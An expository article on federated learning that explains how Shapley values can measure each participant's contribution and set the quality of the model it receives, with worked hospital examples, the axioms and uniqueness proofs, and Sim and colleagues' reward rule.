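# Using the Shapley value to decide how good a model each participant in federated learning receives

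## Federated learning and the question of who gets which model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several separate owners. Each owner (a hospital, a bank, someone with a phone) trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Medical researchers also have reason to use it, because cost, privacy and regulation keep patient records scattered over many health systems, even where the total number of patients is large (Boutros, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, 2026).

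When training ends, every participant normally holds the same model, regardless of how much its data improved the result. Since about 2020, some researchers have proposed instead giving each participant a model whose quality matches its contribution. They usually measure contribution with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that averages what a participant adds over all the orders in which the participants could join.

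### One round of training

A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written together as $w$. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions on the training examples get worse. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter: it shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A step of gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope,

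$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $\ell(w;b)$ is the loss on a small batch $b$ of examples, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Test accuracy is the usual check afterwards. It is the share of examples the model gets right in a set it never trained on.

McMahan and colleagues call their procedure federated averaging. One round goes as follows.

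1. The server picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current model, $w_t$.
2. Each participant $k$ takes gradient steps on its own data, batch by batch, going through the data once or several times. It ends up with its own version of the model, $w^k_{t+1}$.
3. The participant uploads the result. Its update is the change it made, $w^k_{t+1} - w_t$.
4. The server averages the versions, weighting each by the number of examples behind it: $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$, where $n_k$ is the participant's number of examples and $n$ is the total.

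The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. For example, suppose one parameter is 1.00, and three participants with 400, 400 and 200 records return 1.20, 1.10 and 0.70 after local training. Their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the new value is 0.48 + 0.44 + 0.14 = 1.06. Averaging their updates of +0.20, +0.10 and −0.30 with the same weights gives +0.06, which leads to the same new value. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter.

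Averaging the parameters of separately trained models can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server gives every participant the same model at the start of each round, and it poses a difficulty for schemes that give participants unequal models.

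Some participants usually have far more data than others, and the kind of data differs too. A children's hospital and a heart clinic, for example, see different patients. If every participant held a random share of one pool, its own loss would on average equal the loss on the whole pool. With uneven data, a participant's loss can be a very poor guide to the loss on everyone's data. Unevenness also makes the question of reward interesting, because some updates help the common model a good deal and others barely help or even damage it.

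Four American cancer centers run a federation of this sort, the Cancer AI Alliance. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes a project to predict which patients whose cancer has spread to the bones would benefit most from early radiation. Each center trains on roughly 70% of its de-identified data and keeps the rest for testing. A central location merges the results, and the updated model goes back to every center. Dana-Farber, another member, says the alliance's first eight projects use data from over 1 million patients. Clinical deployment of federated learning is still rare, reported in only 13% of the studies in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review.

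### Why a participant might object to the common model

Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, give the example of several banks that want to build a credit-score predictor for small and medium firms. A large bank with good data would improve the predictor most. But its smaller rivals would receive the same predictor, and the large bank might lose market share to them, so it may prefer to hold back its best data.

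In *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024) put the worry in economic terms, assuming that each participant chooses how much to contribute, incurs a cost for every extra unit, and values the quality of the model it gets. Under ordinary federated learning, a participant gets the full benefit of the others' work however little it contributes, so its only return on an extra batch of records is the improvement that batch makes to the common model. That improvement shrinks as the data grow, while the cost of a batch stays the same. Wu and colleagues prove that a participant will contribute more if its access to the others' work rises with its own contribution, provided that more access still improves its model.

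It is much less clear how often real institutions behave like this. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on fairness in the field, of which 26 dealt with rewards for contribution. Five of the 26 had a real use case, and just one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. The cancer centers set up a federation that gives everyone the merged model. The argument from reluctant participants therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. It is most plausible where institutions compete in the same market, a setting that Taik and colleagues class as "cross-silo" federated learning, as opposed to "cross-device" learning, which involves very large numbers of phones and sensors.

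### Why pay in model quality

A designer could give every participant the same model and pay the better contributors. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, decided against this for the cases they considered, such as hospitals and farms. A jointly trained diabetes model does not by itself earn anything, so there may be no revenue to share, and a government that encourages the project may be unable to pay firms out of taxes. If the participants are to pay each other, they have to agree on the total, and some with valuable data have no funds. Sim and colleagues also argue that a hospital mostly wants a better model from the project.

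There is also no agreed exchange rate between gradients and dollars, which *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) treats as an open problem. Wu and colleagues add that participants bear their costs throughout training and can leave halfway, so a payment at the end may come too late to keep them.

These reasons apply to particular settings and don't rule out money everywhere. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) claims more generally that participants often care more about accuracy than about payment, which seems right for hospitals but less so for someone taking part with their phone. In *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine model rewards with payments because parties differ in their budgets and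 in how much they need from the others.

Models can be copied for free, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out, so the server could give every participant the best one. If it instead rewards participants with models of different quality, it has to give some of them a worse model than it could have.

### Measuring, rewarding and delivering

A scheme of this kind must determine how to measure a participant's contribution, what reward the contribution earns, and how to deliver that reward. The literature often treats these as one question, though answering one leaves the others largely unanswered.

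Suppose one participant scores 20 for contribution and another scores 10. The second might then receive a model half as good, a slightly worse one, or the same model with a smaller payment. Even accurate scores don't determine which of these rewards to choose. *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) explicitly separates measurement from reward. It provides a way to allocate and deliver unequal models and lets the user plug in any measure of contribution. The method of Wu and colleagues also accepts any measure, such as the size of participants' datasets, how often they take part or how timely their data are.

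Delivering models of different quality is a separate problem, because in ordinary federated learning the server sends participants the full model every round. Wu and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to add noise to the models of weaker contributors after training ends. This is too late, since any participant can keep the last clean copy it received.

Some work on "fairness" measures contributions but does not use them to decide how good a model each participant receives. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, score each participant's influence on the course of training and use the scores as weights when the server averages the updates. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 20% and then 50% of the participants corrupting their labels, and it reached the highest final test accuracy of the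 methods they compared. This is a good result for protecting a shared model from bad updates. However, a larger weight only increases a participant's influence over the shared model, and the participant receives no better a model than the others do. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) defines collaborative fairness as higher rewards for those who contribute more, but it also implements this through averaging weights. Xu and colleagues use one running score both to weight a participant's update and to set the quality of what it downloads, so a reader of their results has to separate the two effects.

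### Which fairness

In federated learning, "fairness" refers to several aims, some of which conflict. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, including fairness in how long participants wait for their payouts. Three aims are relevant to what follows.

Under contribution-based fairness, which many papers call collaborative fairness, participants who contribute more should receive more. Lyu and colleagues require only that a high contributor get a better model than a low contributor, while other, stronger definitions require rewards to be proportional to contributions.

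Performance fairness has the opposite goal, equal accuracy for all participants. Under the definition that Taik and colleagues found to be dominant, one model is fairer than another if its accuracy varies less across participants. A related version aims to raise accuracy for the worst-off participant. Neither is equivalent to giving everyone the same model, since a single model can be right for 90% of the patients at one hospital and 80% at another.

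Fairness between demographic groups concerns the people about whom the model makes predictions, for instance whether it flags men and women for treatment at similar rates. A hospital could receive the model its contribution earned and that model could still serve its older patients badly. The participant that contributes most to accuracy also may not contribute most to this kind of fairness. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) used an approximate Shapley value to score each participant's contributions separately for the model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to inputs designed to fool it, and its fairness across groups. No participant scored best on all three, and the scores were largely independent.

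Rewarding contribution can conflict with keeping participants equal in practice too. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, observed a "rich get richer" effect in earlier schemes, which discourages participants with fewer resources from joining. Their scheme ties rewards to contributions at first, but the rewards become equal in the long run.

### Three hospitals

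For example, hospitals A, B and C might want to train a diagnostic model. A and B treat similar patients, so their data overlap. C has less data, from a different population.

A coalition is any subset of the participants, and the full coalition contains all of them. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the quality of the model its members would produce together. In this example, worth is measured in points of test accuracy above an untrained model. The empty coalition trains nothing, so its worth is 0.

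| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0 |
| A | 24 |
| B | 24 |
| C | 12 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 36 |
| B and C | 36 |
| A, B and C | 42 |

Suppose an untrained model is right half the time. Then hospital A's standalone model, trained on its own data alone, reaches 74% accuracy, C's reaches 62%, and the joint model reaches 92%. Every hospital gains from working together.

The marginal contribution of participant i to a coalition S is the value it adds by joining, v(S with i) minus v(S). C adds 12 points to any coalition it joins. A adds 24 points when it starts alone or joins C, but only 6 when B is already in the coalition, because B's data already cover most of what A's data do. The same is true of B with the roles reversed.

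Two simple rules for measuring contribution rank the hospitals in opposite orders on the same data. Judged by their standalone models, A and B tie at 24 and C comes last with 12. Judged by what the full coalition would lose if a hospital left, C comes first with 12, and A and B tie at 6. Sim and colleagues reject both rules because each is based on a single coalition per participant and ignores the rest. If v(AC) were 30 instead of 36, for example, A would be less useful to C, but A would still score 24 by the first rule and 6 by the second. They instead use the Shapley value, which accounts for A's marginal contribution to every coalition it could join.

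## The Shapley value and the axioms behind it

Lloyd Shapley worked out the Shapley value as a doctoral student at Princeton and published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Narahari (2012) recounts in *The Shapley Value* that Shapley started from a few conditions, or axioms, that any measure of a player's prospects in a cooperative game should meet. He then proved that exactly one formula meets all of them.

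Researchers in federated learning often rely on that result. KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, call the Shapley value a principled way to attribute contributions and list the axioms it satisfies. How well those axioms justify using the value depends on whether they make sense for a shared model.

### Averaging over the six orders

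Suppose hospitals A, B and C join the project one at a time, in one of the six possible orders, chosen at random, and each gets credit for the points of accuracy it adds when it joins. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines the Shapley value this way.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 24 | 6 | 12 |
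| B, A, C | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 12 |

The three averages are the hospitals' Shapley values, and they total 42, the worth of the full coalition.

Listing orders soon becomes wasteful, because a participant's marginal contribution depends on who is already there and not on the order in which they came. Grouping the orders by coalition gives the usual formula. For n participants, with N the full coalition, the Shapley value of participant i is

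$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum is over every coalition S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining participants can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three hospitals, A arrives first with probability 1/3, after only B with probability 1/6, after only C with probability 1/6, and last with probability 1/3. A's value is 24/3 + 6/6 + 24/6 + 6/3 = 15 again.

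### The four axioms

A credit rule turns a table of worths into a credit $\phi_i$ for each participant. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists the four axioms that are now standard for such rules.

- Efficiency: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$. The credits add up to the worth of the full coalition. All 42 points of the joint model go to some hospital, and nobody gets credit for points the model doesn't have.
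- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$. A and B improve every model equally, so they get equal credit, even if one is a famous teaching hospital.
- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every S, then $\phi_i = 0$. A hospital whose records never improve any model gets no credit, however many records it has.
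- Additivity: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ for any two tables v and w over the same participants. Suppose v counts the extra correct diagnoses among younger test patients and w counts those among older ones. Then a hospital's credit for all the patients is the sum of its credits for the two groups.

Shapley's own list had only three axioms: symmetry, additivity and a "carrier" axiom that combines efficiency and null player. Under the carrier axiom, if only the members of some coalition ever affect the worths, those members divide the whole total among themselves. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives this version in its entry *Shapley value*.

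### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The Université Paris-Dauphine lecture notes *The Shapley value* and Narahari both prove uniqueness by breaking a table of worths into simple games. Each coalition T has a simple game, $u_T$, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. In the simple game for A and B, for example, the coalitions AB and ABC are worth 1 and all others are worth 0.

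1. Every table is a sum of simple games, each multiplied by some number: $v = \sum_T c_T u_T$. To find the numbers, start with single participants, where $c_T$ is just the standalone worth, and work up to larger coalitions. At each one, $c_T$ is the part of v(T) that the smaller coalitions inside T haven't already accounted for, so $c_T = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} c_R$. There is never a choice to make, so each table has only one such breakdown.
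2. Now consider one piece, $c_T u_T$, as a game of its own. Participants outside T add nothing, and by the null player axiom they get 0. Those inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal credit. By efficiency their credits add up to $c_T$. Each member of T must therefore get $c_T / |T|$.
3. By additivity, a participant's credit in the whole table is the sum of its credits in the pieces: $\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} c_T / |T|$.

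So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and we still have to check that the average over orders does. In any order, each marginal contribution is the change in worth when a participant joins, so the contributions add up to v(N), and their averages do too. A null player adds zero in every order, so its average is zero. Swapping two interchangeable participants in every order leaves the averages unchanged, so the two receive the same value. A participant's marginal contribution under v + w is the sum of its contributions under v and under w, so its averages also add.

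In the hospital table, the coefficients for A, B and C alone are 24, 24 and 12. A and B are worth 30 together but 48 separately, so their pair has a coefficient of −18. A and C together are worth 36, which equals 24 + 12, so their pair has a coefficient of 0, as does the pair of B and C. These coefficients add up to 24 + 24 + 12 − 18 = 42, which is what all three hospitals are worth together, so the coefficient for the three is also 0. A and B split the −18 equally, so each gets 24 − 18/2 = 15, and C gets 12.

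The −18 stands for the overlap between A's and B's data. The axioms split this loss equally, 9 points each.

### Leave-one-out credit

The simpler rule that scored the hospitals 6, 6 and 12 is called leave-one-out, and it gives participant i a credit of v(N) − v(N without i). It ranks C first, while the Shapley value ranks A and B first.

A different way of writing the Shapley value, which KhademSohi and colleagues take from the game theorist Owen, makes it easier to see why. Suppose every other participant joins independently with probability q, and let $e_i(q)$ be what participant i then adds on average. The Shapley value is the average of this quantity over all q from 0 to 1:

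$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq$$

Hospital A adds 24 points if B is absent and 6 if B is present, so $e_A(q) = 24 - 18q$. At q = 0 nobody else has joined, so A adds its standalone worth of 24. At q = 1 everyone else has joined, so A adds its leave-one-out credit of 6. A's average over all q from 0 to 1 is 15. C adds 12 at every q, so A adds more than C until q reaches two thirds, and less after that.

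Leave-one-out credit is the right measure of what the project would lose if C left. But it is a fragile measure of contribution, since A's score would rise from 6 to 24 if B withdrew first. The Shapley value averages what a hospital adds over every order in which the hospitals could join, including those in which A joins before others have supplied similar data.

The difference is greatest when participants are close substitutes. Shapley considers a market in which a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and single gloves are worthless. If two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove, the group can still sell a pair for a dollar after either right-glove owner leaves, so leave-one-out gives both of them zero. The Shapley value gives them a sixth of a dollar each and the left-glove owner two thirds. Like the right-glove owners, two hospitals with identical records would get no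 credit under leave-one-out, even if all of the model's accuracy came from those records.

Leave-one-out credits also don't add up to v(N) in general, as Hart points out. In the hospital case they add up to 24, while v(N) is 42. They satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity, so efficiency is the only one of the four axioms they violate. Anyone who gives up efficiency needs some other reason to prefer the Shapley value to leave-one-out.

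Sim and colleagues have a condition called strict desirability, under which participant i should get more than j if i adds more than j to at least one coalition and never adds less. Suppose A's standalone worth were 26 instead of 24 and the rest of the table stayed the same. A would then add at least as much as B to every coalition and more on its own, but leave-one-out would still score both at 6. The Shapley value would give A about 15.7 and B about 14.7. Strict desirability doesn't determine how A and C rank, because A adds more than C to the empty coalition but less than C to a coalition with B in it. Their ranking depends on how much weight each case gets.

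The two measures are also directly linked. Hart and Mas-Colell looked for a second table, which they called the potential, whose leave-one-out credits do add up to the original worth for every coalition. Hart reports that exactly one such table exists if the empty coalition is set at 0, and that its leave-one-out credits are the Shapley values. For the hospitals, the potential of each single hospital is its standalone worth. The potential of AB is (30 + 24 + 24)/2 = 39, that of AC and of BC is 36, and that of ABC is (42 + 39 + 36 + 36)/3 = 51. Leaving out A lowers the potential from 51 to 36, so A's Shapley value is 15. Leaving out C lowers it to 39, so C's is 12.

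### How well the axioms hold up as fairness

Symmetry is hard to object to if credit is only for accuracy, but it takes no account of anything outside the table. Hospital A may have spent ten years collecting records by hand while B bought similar ones last month, and they still receive equal credit. A rule without symmetry could use a single order of arrival, say by founding date, and give A 24, B 6 and C 12. This rule satisfies the other three axioms, and a consortium that wanted to reward its founders might prefer it.

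People don't follow the null player axiom when they divide money, even though it seems hard to object to. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) told subjects what each coalition among three recipients was worth and asked them to split the total. The subjects' own pay didn't depend on the split. In one version the worths came from the recipients' performance on a quiz, and in another from random assignment. On average the choices were consistent with symmetry and additivity, but subjects clearly violated the null player axiom by giving money to recipients who added nothing to any coalition.

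The average choices in the quiz version closely matched a mix of the Shapley value, with a weight of about 37%, and an equal split. In one of de Clippel and Rozen's examples, three musicians earn $900 as a trio and $800, $600 or $400 as duos, depending on who plays. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200, while the quiz version's mix would give them about $337, $300 and $263. When de Clippel and Rozen asked about musicians directly, in a third version with larger sums, the weight on the Shapley value was about 1.5 times as large.

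This counts against the claim that the Shapley value is what people ordinarily mean by fair. Its implications for hospitals or banks are less clear. Subjects may just not have wanted a person to go home with nothing, and that sympathy may not extend to a firm that uploads useless updates.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as fairness, even though the subjects' choices fit it. It relates the credits in one game to those in two others, and it isn't obvious why a fair division should respect that relation. The best argument for it involves uncertainty. In Narahari's example, a cricket team has one table of worths if it wins the toss and another if it loses. A player's expected credit should be the same whether one calculates it before the toss or averages the two results afterwards. Similarly, hospitals may not know which patients their model will serve, and it would be odd if their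 credits depended on whether they scored the model on the patient groups separately or together.

But this works only if the quantities add up, as counts of correct diagnoses do. If the hospitals instead measured a model by its accuracy on whichever patient group it served worst, the worth for all patients would not be the sum of the worths for each group, and additivity would not help them. The lecture notes raise a more general objection. Without further assumptions about two games, the axiom implies that they don't interact, but players may behave differently in the combined game than in either one alone.

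The uniqueness proof also applies additivity to games that nobody would set up, such as the one in which A and B are jointly worth −18. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the game being studied, where a subgame is the same game restricted to some of its players. The hospitals therefore don't have to accept additivity for every possible table, but they still have to accept it for artificial ones.

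Without additivity, other rules become possible. One divides the 42 points in proportion to standalone worth, which gives A and B 16.8 each and C 8.4. When the standalone models are worth something, as they are here, this rule is efficient and symmetric and gives a null player nothing.

### Young's characterisation

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, showed that the Shapley value can be characterized without additivity. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that a participant's credit not fall if the game changes so that its marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

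A participant's credit can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions. If these are the same in two games, the condition applies in both directions, so the credits must be equal. The proof in Young's 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, uses induction on the number of simple games in the table's breakdown. The hospital table illustrates the idea.

1. To find A's credit, remove the simple games for B alone (24) and C alone (12). They don't affect what A adds to any coalition, so A's credit stays the same. The remaining table has two pieces, 24 for any coalition with A in it and −18 for any coalition with both A and B. Its full coalition is worth 6.
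2. C adds nothing in this table. Its marginal contributions are the same as in a game where every worth is zero, and there efficiency and symmetry give everyone zero. So C gets 0.
3. B adds −18 when A is present and nothing otherwise, which is what it would add if the −18 piece were the whole game. In that game C again gets 0, and A and B are interchangeable, so they get −9 each. B therefore gets −9 here too.
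4. By efficiency, A gets what is left: 6 − 0 − (−9) = 15.

Young's condition, strong monotonicity, implies additivity when combined with efficiency and symmetry, a result Hart calls surprising. Someone who accepts efficiency and symmetry but rejects additivity must therefore reject strong monotonicity as well. Young remarked that the condition seems only slightly stronger than giving nothing to players who add nothing, but this may understate its strength.

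Suppose C collects more data and now adds 18 points to every coalition instead of 12. The joint model rises to 48, and what A adds to each coalition stays the same. Under the Shapley value, A stays at 15 and C gets all 6 extra points. Under the proportional rule, A's credit rises from 16.8 to about 17.5, although A contributes nothing more. The Shapley value seems clearly better here as a measure of contribution, but it is more debatable as a way to divide benefits, because partners in a joint project often share in each other's improvements. The observers in de Clippel and Rozen's experiment, who leaned towards an equal split, would presumably have given A some of C's gain.

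Young thought his result supported using the Shapley value where the underlying game keeps changing, as in dividing the costs of a joint project. Federated learning fits that description quite well, since participants collect new data all the time.

A third characterisation, which the lecture notes attribute to Myerson, is closer to an everyday idea of fair dealing. The Shapley value is the only efficient rule under which any two participants gain or lose the same amount from each other's presence. If B had never joined, A's Shapley value would be 24 instead of 15, so B's presence lowers A's value by 9 points, and A's presence lowers B's by the same amount. A and C, whose data don't overlap, have no effect on each other's credit.

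### What the theorem takes for granted

All of these results start from a table with a number for every coalition. KhademSohi and colleagues would fill it with the accuracy of the model each coalition trains, measured on data the server holds. The table has 2ⁿ entries, which is 1,024 for ten participants and over a million for twenty, so in practice people estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders or coalitions. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't validate the numbers in the table. A different test set could make C's patients count for more, and the resulting Shapley values would still satisfy the axioms.

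Shapley explained that using a single number for a coalition's worth involves further assumptions. The number is what the coalition can secure regardless of what everyone else does. A coalition of competing banks arguably has no such fixed worth, because the profit one bank makes from a credit model depends on what models its rivals have. The players must also measure their benefits on a common scale and be able to transfer them freely within the coalition, as they could with money. Accuracy can't be transferred this way, since a hospital can't give three points of accuracy to another hospital.

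Finally, efficiency requires a total to divide. In many classical games, dividing it by the Shapley value leaves every player at least as well off as it would be alone. The lecture notes prove this for superadditive games, in which two separate groups can always get at least as much together as they get in total apart. (A group of players may still do better by leaving. In one of the notes' examples, two players could make 90 together but have Shapley values that add up to 85.) Accuracy usually isn't superadditive when data overlap. A and B are worth 24 each but only 30 together, and A gets a credit of 15, well below the 24 it could reach alone.

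This does no harm if the 15 is only a score. But a hospital that received a model worth 15 points would have done better by not joining, and the server can avoid this by giving the 42-point model to all three. Proposals for model rewards therefore keep the Shapley value as a measure of contribution and replace efficiency with a condition that suits rewards the server can copy.

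## Adapting the axioms to a model that can be copied

Efficiency makes sense for money, because paying one participant leaves less for the others. But a model can be copied, so hospital A can receive the joint model without taking anything from B or C. If all three hospitals received the 42-point model, their rewards would add up to 126, three times v(N).

If the server followed the axiom anyway, it would give the hospitals models worth 15, 15 and 12 points, and none of them could use the 42-point model they had built together.

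Sim and colleagues therefore wrote new conditions for the rewards.

### What the rewards must satisfy

Let $r_i$ be the quality of the model that participant i receives, measured on the same scale as v. The first four conditions are about which rewards are possible and worth accepting.

- Non-negativity: $r_i \geq 0$ for everyone.
- Feasibility: $r_i \leq v(N)$ for everyone. The server can't hand out a better model than the full coalition can make, because it would have to invent data.
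- Weak efficiency: $r_i = v(N)$ for at least one participant.
- Individual rationality: $r_i \geq v(\{i\})$ for everyone. Nobody receives a model worse than its standalone model.

Weak efficiency replaces the old axiom. It requires that at least one participant receive the best model, worth v(N), which rules out the waste in the example above, where nobody did. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) explains that a strong version, which would give v(N) to everyone, would maximise the total benefit but leave no way to reward contribution.

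Four more conditions define fairness.

- Uselessness: the null player axiom, applied to models. A participant that never adds anything gets $r_i = 0$.
- Symmetry: interchangeable participants get equally good models.
- Strict desirability: $r_i > r_j$ if i sometimes adds more than j and never adds less.
- Strict monotonicity: suppose the worth of at least one coalition containing i rises, no such coalition's worth falls, and coalitions without i stay the same. Then $r_i$ rises, provided that the new v(N) is higher than the old $r_i$.

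The uselessness axiom is harsher when the reward is a model than when it is money, because the server withholds something it could copy for free. But the axiom applies to few participants. A hospital whose records duplicate another's is not useless under the axiom, because its data would still have value if it were the only participant.

Additivity is missing from the list, and the rule that Sim and colleagues arrive at does not satisfy it.

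Sim and colleagues treat the last two conditions, stability and group welfare, as desirable but optional. Group welfare is the sum of the rewards, which should be as high as possible. Stability means that no coalition has a reason to leave. In classical theory, a coalition S stays if its members' rewards add up to at least v(S), since v(S) is all they could divide among themselves after leaving. But a model can be copied, so every member of a departing coalition could have the full v(S). The new definition therefore requires every coalition S to contain at least one member i with $r_i \geq v(S)$, who would gain nothing by leaving and so has no reason to agree to it.

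### From Shapley values to model quality

Sim and colleagues prove that the Shapley values satisfy the four fairness conditions, but these values fail weak efficiency. To fix this, we can look for a function g that turns Shapley values into rewards, $r_i = g(\phi_i)$. If g is strictly increasing and g(0) = 0, the rewards also satisfy uselessness, symmetry and strict desirability. Weak efficiency and feasibility together require g to map the largest Shapley value, $\phi_{max}$, to v(N).

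The simplest such function multiplies every Shapley value by the same constant, v(N)/$\phi_{max}$. For the three hospitals, the constant is 42/15 = 2.8. A and B each get 42 and C gets 12 × 2.8 = 33.6, so every hospital does far better than it would alone.

However, proportional rewards can violate individual rationality. Sim and colleagues give an example with two parties, where party 1's data are worth 7, party 2's are worth 5, and the two together are worth 8. Party 1 adds 7 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Party 2 adds 5 or 1, so its Shapley value is 3. Party 1 gets the joint model, worth 8, and party 2 gets a model worth (8/5) × 3 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could reach by training alone.

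This happens because the participants' data overlap. When data have diminishing returns, a participant adds the most value when it joins first, so its Shapley value is at most its standalone worth. Multiplying the Shapley values by a constant makes up the difference only if the constant is large enough. Party 2 would need a constant of at least 5/3 ≈ 1.67, the ratio of its standalone worth to its Shapley value, but the constant is only 1.6.

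Sim and colleagues solve this by raising the ratio of Shapley values to a power ρ between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{max}}\right)^{\rho} v(N)$$

At ρ = 1 this is the proportional rule. A smaller ρ brings the ratio closer to 1, which moves every reward towards v(N) without changing their order. Individual rationality requires $(\phi_i/\phi_{max})^\rho\, v(N) \geq v(\{i\})$. Dividing by v(N) and taking logarithms gives

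$$\rho \log\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{max}} \geq \log\frac{v(\{i\})}{v(N)}$$

The logarithm on the left is negative for anyone below the top, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. Taking the strictest case over all such participants gives the bound

$$\rho \leq \rho_r = \min_i \frac{\log\big(v(\{i\})/v(N)\big)}{\log\big(\phi_i/\phi_{max}\big)}$$

A participant with the largest Shapley value gets v(N) whatever ρ is, so it places no limit on ρ. For party 2, ρ can be at most log(5/8)/log(3/5), or about 0.92. For hospital C, the upper bound is about 5.6, so any ρ up to 1 satisfies it.

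| Participant | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.92 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Party 2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8 |
| Hospitals A and B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Hospital C | 33.6 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 42 |

Lowering ρ narrows the top contributor's lead but never reduces its accuracy. Group welfare is highest at ρ = 0, where everyone gets the joint model. The fairness conditions fail there because even a useless participant would get that model, but they hold for every positive ρ. The conditions mostly determine who gets more than whom and barely limit how much more, so at ρ = 0.01 hospital C would get 41.9 points and the rewards would still count as fair.

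### The bound for stability

Stability is harder to check because there are so many coalitions, but Sim and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only one check per participant. For each participant i, let $L_i$ be the coalition of everyone whose Shapley value is at most $\phi_i$, including i. The rewards are stable if $r_i \geq v(L_i)$ for every i. To see why, let i be the member with the largest Shapley value in any coalition S. Everyone in S is also in $L_i$. If adding participants never lowers a coalition's worth, v(S) is at most v($L_i$), and so at most $r_i$. Participant i would therefore gain nothing by leaving with S.

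The bound on ρ has the same form as before, with $L_i$ in place of i alone:

$$\rho \leq \rho_s = \min_i \frac{\log\big(v(L_i)/v(N)\big)}{\log\big(\phi_i/\phi_{max}\big)}$$

Since $L_i$ is worth at least as much as i alone, $\rho_s$ is never larger than $\rho_r$, and stable rewards are always individually rational.

The hospitals' rewards are stable even at ρ = 1. C receives a 33.6-point model and could make a 36-point model with B, but B would refuse because it already has the 42-point model.

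### Side effects of scaling to the top contributor

Strict monotonicity is the hardest of the fairness conditions to prove, because the rule divides by the largest Shapley value, which one participant's better data could also raise. Sim and colleagues show that an improvement in i's data raises $\phi_i$ at least as much as it raises the value of any other participant j. The improvement affects what j adds only in joining orders where i comes before j. In each of those orders, j's contribution grows by at most the rise in worth of the coalition that j completes. If i and j swap places, i completes the same coalition, and i's contribution grows by the whole rise. So the ratio of i's value to the largest value can't fall.

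This protects only the participant whose data improved. In the earlier example where hospital C collects more data, the joint model rises to 48 points and C becomes the top contributor, with a Shapley value of 18 against 15 for A and B. At ρ = 1, C gets the 48-point model, while A and B get 48 × 15/18 = 40 points, down from 42. Their models get worse even though their own contributions haven't changed and the joint model has improved. The Shapley values satisfy Young's strong monotonicity, which rules out such a drop, but the rewards don't. A and B avoid the loss only if ρ is about 0.73 or less.

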